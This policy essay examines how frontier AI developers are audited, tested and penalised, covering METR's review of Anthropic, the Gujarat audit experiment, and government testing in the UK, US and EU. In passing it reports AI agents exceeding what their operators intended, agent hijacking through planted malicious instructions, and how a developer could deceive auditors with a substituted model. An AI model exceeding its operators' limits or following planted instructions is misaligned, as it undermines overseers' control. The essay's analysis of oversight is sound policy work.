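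METR had also criticized an earlier report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in its May review but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the model's use, which had too small a sample and answers that were too coarse, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because later tests, including its own, suggested that the model could not do the research.

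METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and it published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them. An auditor with no legal power can evidently get a company to correct its work. But the updated review states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold the non-public evidence the report relied on.

### The right to redact

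Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November findings before METR published them. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the removed information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

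Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because if the company has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the details would help its competitors do the same and increase the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular deletion serves. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Readers know that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop it, but they can't examine the reasoning.

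The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's account of the risk that its models pursue aims nobody intended. Anthropic could have removed any passage or vetoed the whole review, but it asked only for minor changes and redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had much less to reveal. Auditors who see more will usually have to leave more out, so a lack of redactions may mean only that a review was shallow.

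Before METR's report came out, Cotra had argued that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for an auditor to verify or disprove. She would rather investigators produce new evidence, which other companies could learn from and independent scientists could use to reach their own conclusions. Publication also lets outsiders judge the auditor, since it is hard to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one when a firm publishes only a verdict. Cotra thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach came fairly close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Readers of the report on Anthropic cannot do that for much of the evidence that mattered most.

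Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors must keep some details from the public. They propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. This arrangement would not satisfy Cotra's independent scientists, but it would let an official check whether the redactions hid anything that required action. To the same end, Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence.

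### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. The levels grade the audit, not the company, so a highly reliable audit could still find that a developer's safeguards are poor.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. The paper equates this level with the best practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as a starting point for every frontier developer. AAL-2 requires the auditor to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the company more broadly. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

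At AAL-3, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. For example, a developer could give the auditor altered logs and a model that has the same name as the one its customers use but much weaker hacking abilities. An auditor who trusts the developer to supply the right model would pass it. To rule out this kind of deception, the auditor would need a way to establish which model was running on which computers and whether the records were complete. Brundage and colleagues think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and they call for research and trials to make both possible.

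METR's November work resembles AAL-2 in its access to private data and staff, but it examined one question instead of the whole company. A developer determined to deceive METR might have succeeded. With evaluators working in their offices for weeks, the risk of discovery would deter most companies from trying, but it does not rule out deception.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion, whatever its level of assurance, can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. The usual yearly audit comes from accounting, where the past year's profits do not change during the audit. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes decisions,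 with automated monitoring and a new review after a major release or serious incident.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, including METR, which would gain work and influence if companies adopted its proposals. That is a reason to ask for evidence that audits change what companies do, although it doesn't make the levels less useful. Such evidence barely exists for AI, but there is a good experiment on factories.

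### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $4 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the contract for another five years. He would lose $20 million if the developer replaced him over a harsh report, but he would lose nothing by writing a mild one unless somebody discovered the truth. Even an auditor who would never lie may interpret doubtful results more kindly when he works closely with the people he is judging.

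This conflict is common outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency probably had more business to lose. But a comparison like this cannot show what would happen if the arrangement changed. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such a change with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

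Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified members and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

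The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Factories in the ordinary system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were clearly not taking all the measurements they reported.

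### The Gujarat experiment

The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and assigned them at random to two groups. In 2009 and 2010, 240 factories stayed in the ordinary system, while 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace him.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
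- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within about two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect a check. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories above the legal limit for fine particles in smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

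| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that repeat checks placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as just under the limit | 27% | About 8% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The particle readings show that some cheating continued, but the system had been nearly useless before and now gave informative results.

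In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that each firm reported more truthfully under the new rules. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. The higher fee can't fully explain it either. It exceeded the ordinary price by about 21,000 rupees, but visiting a factory and measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers. An average auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have taken the larger fee and kept inventing the numbers.

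The factories responded to the honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new rules than in the other group. A drop of that size would move a factory from the middle of a bell curve to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cited about a quarter of the factories for violations and cut off water or electricity to roughly one in ten.

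The researchers introduced the new rules together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Data from the second year suggest that paying auditors for accuracy helped separately, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the rules depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. And if a fixed fee didn't cover the cost of an audit, auditors would have to audit less thoroughly.

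### Applying the lesson to AI

A public body could copy most of this for frontier developers. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each company and pay them all from a levy on the industry. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model within two weeks. If an auditor reported that a model had completed 38 hacking tasks and the second team found that it completed 90, the body would learn that the model may be more capable than reported and that the auditor may have tested it poorly.

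Repeat checks would work less well for the other jobs that auditors do. Unlike honest engineers measuring the smoke from one chimney, who should get similar figures, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a company's monitoring is adequate. An official could not treat that disagreement as evidence of cheating. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the same data. A scheme that paid evaluators for agreeing with each other might also discourage an evaluator who had noticed something new from reporting it.

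Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, far fewer than the 42 audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat experiment or the 34 in its second. If a public body assigned AI evaluators at random each year, one might leave a company knowing its most valuable secrets and start work at a competitor a month later. Strict confidentiality agreements and waiting periods would help. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

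Their proposed "auditor of auditors" would supply some of what made the Gujarat rules effective. It would be a nonprofit body that accredits auditors under government-approved standards and can revoke the accreditation. The model is the board that the United States created in 2002 to oversee companies' accountants. After that reform, companies still paid their own accountants, and Congress did not require them to change accounting firms regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of such a requirement.

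Auditors can depend on a developer for more than payment. METR takes no money from Anthropic for its reviews, but it relies on the company for access, without which its reports would contain little that others couldn't write. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is neither independent nor large enough, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to decline the job.

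Gyges wrote this in September. In November, METR told the public that Anthropic had understated a dangerous trend, which is evidence against the suspicion that friendship would keep METR quiet. The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish, and nobody could have overruled the company.

A government would also have to act on what auditors find. The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because accurate readings went to a regulator that could disconnect their electricity. Under the White House accord, audit reports will go only to each company's board of directors. If the Gujarat reports had gone only to the factories' boards, the dirtiest factories would probably have had little reason to spend money on filters.

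### Which laws require an audit

Few laws require frontier developers to hire an auditor. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York modelled its RAISE Act on SB 53 and also leaves audits optional. Illinois appears to have gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits of large frontier developers.

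A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose the most serious risks, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches early and still can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception may be realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more of them. The company chooses the evaluators, and the requirement does not include a full audit of whether the company follows its framework.

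Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to a full audit duty. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules would have prevented some obvious conflicts of interest in Gujarat, but not the main one, because the platform still chooses its auditor.

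The White House accord has no comparable rules. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls being audited, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers.

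Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would benefit if the government required accreditation. But the text of the accord confirms her criticism. Anthropic has filled the gap with its own criteria. It says evaluators need expertise, should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it has named SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. This business may be a small part of Accenture's income because the firm is so large, but the accord lets Anthropic decide whether the connection matters.

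Desai recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent reviews of their work. The reviews could do for AI what the repeat checks did in Gujarat. Disclosure would probably help less, because everyone in Gujarat already knew who was paying the auditors.

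## Testing and inspection by government

Government testers do not depend on developers for their pay, but they still need access to the models. British and American officials test the models that developers agree to show them, while the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2026.

### What officials can learn

In July 2025 CAISI's testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. They found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI at first thought its other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but the testers then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and about half of their attacks succeeded. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and described the episode that September. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards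 against biological misuse.

OpenAI had already tested these safeguards itself, so a second team clearly helped. Private evaluators can do some of the same work, but officials have two advantages. They can use secret knowledge, for example by comparing a model's advice on making a nerve agent with methods that government chemists know to work. They can also run the same tests on several developers' unreleased models and see where the industry is heading. The British AI minister told Parliament that, in the Institute's tests since late 2024, it had taken frontier models only five months to go from one length of cyber task to tasks twice as long (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year, so officials have to keep replacing their tests with harder ones.

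Testing a model reveals little about the company that built it. Before the Hugging Face breach, the weakness was in OpenAI's test environment. Finding it would have required an inspection, in which officials examined the company's computers and questioned its employees. Most of what governments do with frontier AI today is testing.

Testing can also go wrong. Narayan lists the Institute, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations that reported incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. A public body that tests dangerous models needs the same containment and monitoring it would expect of a developer.

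### Access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI both rely on developers' consent to test their models. The first American agreements, signed in 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after their public release. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and other threats to national security. The British institute covers these and also studies whether models might escape human control.

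Companies have reasons to agree to government testing. They get expert testing at no charge, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May 2026 that developers saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

If a test goes badly, the officials tell the developer, which decides what to do. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is encouraging, but the flaws were embarrassing and easy to fix. A developer would have much more reason to resist a finding that a model should stay unreleased for six months. The public learns only what the testers and the company choose to publish. Both institutes have released detailed results for some models and nothing for others.

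Officials don't need a developer's consent to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found, for example, that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. But officials can test a model this way only after its weights are public, when it is too late to withhold it.

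The British institute's access to models depends on developers' consent, which proved fragile in September 2026. On the 22nd, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

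The administration soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Still, an institute that had tested frontier models for almost three years had apparently lost early access to several of them at a foreign government's request, and nobody had broken a law or a contract that Britain could enforce.

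### The British committee's case for a law

A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to access models. The committee praised the Institute's work but pointed out that the Institute is not a regulator. It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

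Even perfect access would not let the Institute overrule a developer. If the Institute concludes that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, but the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough, the developer's view currently prevails. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. The committee published its report on 18 November 2026. By convention, the government replies to select committees within two months, so its formal response is due in January 2027.

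A British law would have limited reach. Most leading developers are based in the United States and China, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Parliament could make access a condition of offering a model in Britain, but a developer could then release its model there late or not at all. If the White House objected again, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments. Even so, an American official would find it harder to ask a company to break British law than to skip a voluntary test.

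Legal compulsion might also make cooperation worse. Developers now volunteer engineers' time and technical details that no statute would list. A company under a legal duty may pass every request to its lawyers and provide only what the law demands. The committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation as well as fill the gap, which probably means using the legal power only when a company refuses.

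### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June created a separate scheme, run mainly by security agencies, that deals only with hacking. The NSA's director uses a secret benchmark to decide which models the scheme covers, and a developer can ask for this decision while still building the model.

The government can use the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. For example, a developer could give the agencies access from 1 September and its partners access from 1 October. The partners, perhaps software makers and electricity companies, could then use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals could use it to exploit them.

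The order is therefore meant to give defenders a head start as much as to judge the model. It does not set a required score or provide for a delay if the agencies dislike what they find. The agencies may share their assessments with the developer "as appropriate". The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, so a model that is harmless by this measure could still be dangerous in other ways.

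The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials finished the detailed framework, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August it showed the details to representatives of more than ten companies at a closed meeting. This round of testing excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The gap is odd because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released.

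Few public bodies know as much about hacking as the NSA, and it already handles secrets. But its job includes breaking into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for that. The NSA could be tempted to keep some flaws secret when the software's makers would want to repair them. The agency is also hard for outsiders to watch. Its deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

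### The dispute over the secret framework

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, which ARI (2026) released, they accept that the government may have to keep some parts secret, but they want to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They argue that showing the rules only to the largest developers puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to know how the current system works before it writes a law. The signatories range from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually campaigns against regulation.

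The benchmark's questions have to stay secret, but the government could disclose the number of days, the agencies' duties and the procedure for resolving a disagreement without revealing any questions. It had published none of this by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

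*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Adam Conner, Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the stronger accusation that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what can happen when the government is unhappy. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

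Two weeks after those controls took effect, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the general release followed the next day. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 cites, likewise thinks that a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

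The order disclaims any licensing power, and the export controls rest on other law, so the government could have imposed them without the order. Both episodes happened before officials finished the framework in August, so they don't show how it has worked since, though they do show how much pressure the administration can apply. OpenAI waited less than two weeks for its general release, a short delay compared with licensing in most industries.

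The accusation is persuasive about a company's freedom to refuse. A developer that had watched a competitor lose its best models for 18 days would be reckless to treat a request from the same government as optional. But "licensing" is too generous a word for the present scheme. A drug maker that applies for a licence knows what it has to prove, gets a decision with reasons, and can challenge that decision in court. An AI developer has no public standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal, and its competitors can't tell whether officials favoured it.

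The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. It worries that a president could use secret discretion to favour his friends, for example by making one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other's.

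### The AI Office's power to test

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the office has requested are not enough. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate a serious risk to the EU, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

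The Office first consults a board of representatives from the member states. The rest of the procedure resembles a request for information under Article 91, with optional talks followed by a formal request backed by fines. The Commission can ask for access through the interface that customers' software uses, or for deeper technical access, including to the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

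This power to demand access is much stronger than an agreement, but the Office can usually use it only later. The Act has no routine period of testing before release, so a developer could sell a model for weeks before the Office had reason to demand access. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models used only internally. Articles 91 and 92 do not let the Office search a developer's premises or question its engineers under oath.

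If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and ultimately to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission does not have to publish the evaluation and must protect the developer's trade secrets, so Europeans may never learn the result of a particular test, even though they know the rules of the process in advance.

| | Agreements (UK AI Security Institute, CAISI) | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Office |
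|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Consent | Consent, under a presidential order | AI Act, with fines for refusal |
| Who is tested | Developers that agree; any model with downloadable weights | Developers that volunteer models the NSA designates; open-weight models left out at first | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| When | Often before release, sometimes after | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Usually after release, when the Office has grounds |
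| Dangers | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons; in Britain also loss of control | Cyberattacks | Any breach of the Act; serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
| After a bad result | The developer decides | No consequence in the order | The Commission can require changes or restrict the model |
| What the public learns | Selected results | Neither the framework nor the benchmark | The rules, but not necessarily the result |

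### What inspection adds to a promise

AI is too new for anyone to have measured whether government inspection makes developers safer. Researchers have studied inspection in older industries, which have thousands of workplaces, enough to compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies that promise to police themselves actually do so. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of these plants had joined a scheme under which the Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. By joining, plants in effect promised to keep policing themselves, and Short and Toffel examined whether their compliance then improved.

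Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can usefully supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

Managers' motives may explain the apparent conflict between the findings about surveillance and threats. A manager who volunteers for a scheme probably believes in it, while one who joins to escape punishment may mainly want to look cooperative. Regular inspection then helps the sincere manager justify the cost of compliance to superiors by pointing out that an inspector may come.

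The agency did not choose at random which plants to inspect, and the plants chose whether to join, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. If inspectors tended to visit the worst plants, the study may even underestimate the benefit of surveillance. A randomized experiment avoids this problem. California's workplace safety agency had unintentionally run something close to one by picking some of its inspections at random from lists of workplaces in dangerous industries.

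David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied these inspections in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). They matched 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The inspected companies were no more likely to fail, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

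The same three researchers later studied random inspections by the federal safety agency and found that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Two programmes run by different agencies therefore had nearly the same effect.

These results apply only partly to AI. California's inspectors can enter a workplace uninvited and fine its owner, so the study measured the effect of inspection backed by penalties. It provides little evidence for the British and American testing agreements, which include neither power. It gives more support to the AI Office, though the power to demand access to a model is different from the power to enter a developer's premises uninvited.

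Workplace inspectors also know what to look for. A missing guard on a saw is dangerous in every factory, whereas an AI inspector may not recognise an important weakness until a model has exploited it. Workplace injuries are also common enough for researchers to count them and estimate whether inspections reduce them. A catastrophe caused by AI may never happen or may happen once, so nobody will be able to show that inspections made it 9% less likely. Officials would have to count lesser events instead, such as models reaching the internet without permission or companies skipping safety tests they had promised to run.

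The finding about surveillance is probably the one that applies best to AI developers, because it concerns managers' motives and not the technology. It is a bad sign for the White House accord, because no inspector will check whether the six companies keep the promises they made in September. The companies also made those promises three months after the government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline. The accord therefore lacks one of the conditions under which plants kept their commitments, and a second is doubtful.

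There are too few frontier developers for a government to repeat the Californian study by inspecting half of them, but it could choose at random what to inspect and when. Each quarter, inspectors might pick one promise at random from each company's safety framework and arrive two days later to check it. For six companies this would mean only 24 inspections a year, but a manager who didn't know which promise would be checked next would have a reason to keep them all.

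### Staff and money

The three testing bodies have very different resources. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but they covered the whole AI Act and the promotion of the industry, and only some worked on the safety of frontier models. The office also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help.

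The think tank IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 employees for CAISI, which would give it a budget similar to its British counterpart's. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, has suggested between $50 million and $100 million. IFP also wants CAISI to station employees inside the developers, as some bills in Congress would require, and to have a direct line to a senior official. It considers this independence more important than the centre's size.

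METR's review of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much work inspection would take. Investigating one question about one company took about 27 person-weeks. Officials would need around 1,650 person-weeks a year, or roughly 36 full-time employees, to investigate ten such questions at each of six companies annually. Doing so every quarter would take about 140 employees. An agency of the size IFP proposes could manage this, but it would have few people left to test models.

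A government can afford this work but will have more trouble finding people who can do it. The proposed budget is about $457,000 per employee, which must also cover computing and offices. Frontier developers can pay these experts far more than a civil servant's salary, and experts who join an agency become more valuable to developers with every model they test.

*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the June order, had lost about a third of its staff, or roughly 1,000 people. It then had to send remaining employees home during a 75-day shutdown of its parent department. In May it was planning to hire more than 300 people. When officials presented the framework in August, the White House had not yet put any single department or official in charge of dealing with the companies.

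The government could easily collect some information without waiting for Congress. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the Defense Production Act, a law designed to secure supplies for national defence, already lets the president survey companies about what they can produce. They suggest asking every frontier developer each quarter what its best models can do, including those it uses only internally. Officials would still have to take the answers largely on trust, but they would know which models to ask to test.

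## Penalties and the power to stop a model

Inspection changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects consequences when a violation is found. The Californian inspectors whose random visits reduced workplace injuries could also fine business owners. The penalties AI developers face vary greatly from one law to the next.

### When a fine deters

Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule, p the probability that the authority catches it, F the fine, and R the business it loses through a damaged reputation. The breach brings in G for certain and costs F + R with probability p. A company that cares only about money therefore keeps its word when

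p(F + R) > G.

Dividing both sides by F + R gives the break-even chance of detection, G/(F + R). A company that thinks its chance of getting caught is lower than this expects to profit from the breach. If G is larger than F + R, the breach is profitable even if the authority catches the company every time.

Suppose a developer skips a promised test to release a model a few weeks early, and gains $200 million by signing up customers before a competitor does, with no harm to its reputation. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. That is half a per cent of the gain, so a single fine can't deter this company, however good the inspectors are.

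The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. That fine deters if the AI Office's chance of detecting such a breach is above 200/900, or about 22%.

Both figures are maximums. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate to the gravity and length of the breach, and it considers what the company promised under the Code of Practice. If it imposed half the maximum fine, it would have to discover 44% of breaches to deter the same company.

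A prosecutor can raise the total penalty by counting more violations. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and a skipped test could be counted once, once for each version of the model, or again for each misleading statement about it. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. But a frontier developer publishes only a few safety documents a year. For penalties to outweigh a $200 million gain, the attorney general would need more than 200 violations at the maximum, and more than 400 if the company had an even chance of not being caught.

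A legislature could instead make the fine grow with the length of the violation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. It would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation would still be cheap, at most $30 million, but a year-long one could cost $365 million, and the developer would then break even if the chance of detection were 55%.

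The table shows how the break-even chance changes with the fine and the loss of reputation, if the gain stays at $200 million:

| Fine | No loss of reputation | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $500 million | Loss of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 1 violation ($1 million) | Never deters | Never deters | 40% | 10% |
| SB 53, 50 violations ($50 million) | Never deters | Never deters | 36% | 10% |
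| SB 53, 300 violations ($300 million) | 67% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| EU maximum ($900 million) | 22% | 20% | 14% | 7% |

If a breach would cost a company $2 billion in lost business, it hardly matters whether California fines it $1 million or $50 million. The fine would mainly make the breach public and official.

### How much reputation is at stake

Economists have estimated R in other industries by measuring how far a company's share price falls when investors learn of its misconduct, then subtracting the legal costs. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin used this method in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) to study American companies that falsified their accounts. They estimated that these companies lost about 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from all legal penalties combined.

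Polluters lost much less from damage to their reputations. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that the market value of companies that broke environmental laws fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. This is probably because false accounts cheat investors, who then charge the company more for capital, whereas pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the company.

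A developer that lies to its business customers about the security of their data resembles the companies with false accounts, while one that skips a test for biological weapons is more like the polluter, because it mostly endangers strangers. Its customers may even be pleased to get the model early. The left-hand columns of the table may therefore be more accurate for the dangers that safety frameworks cover. AI could differ from chemicals, since a company may hesitate to give its passwords to an agent whose developer ignores safety rules, but nobody has measured this yet.

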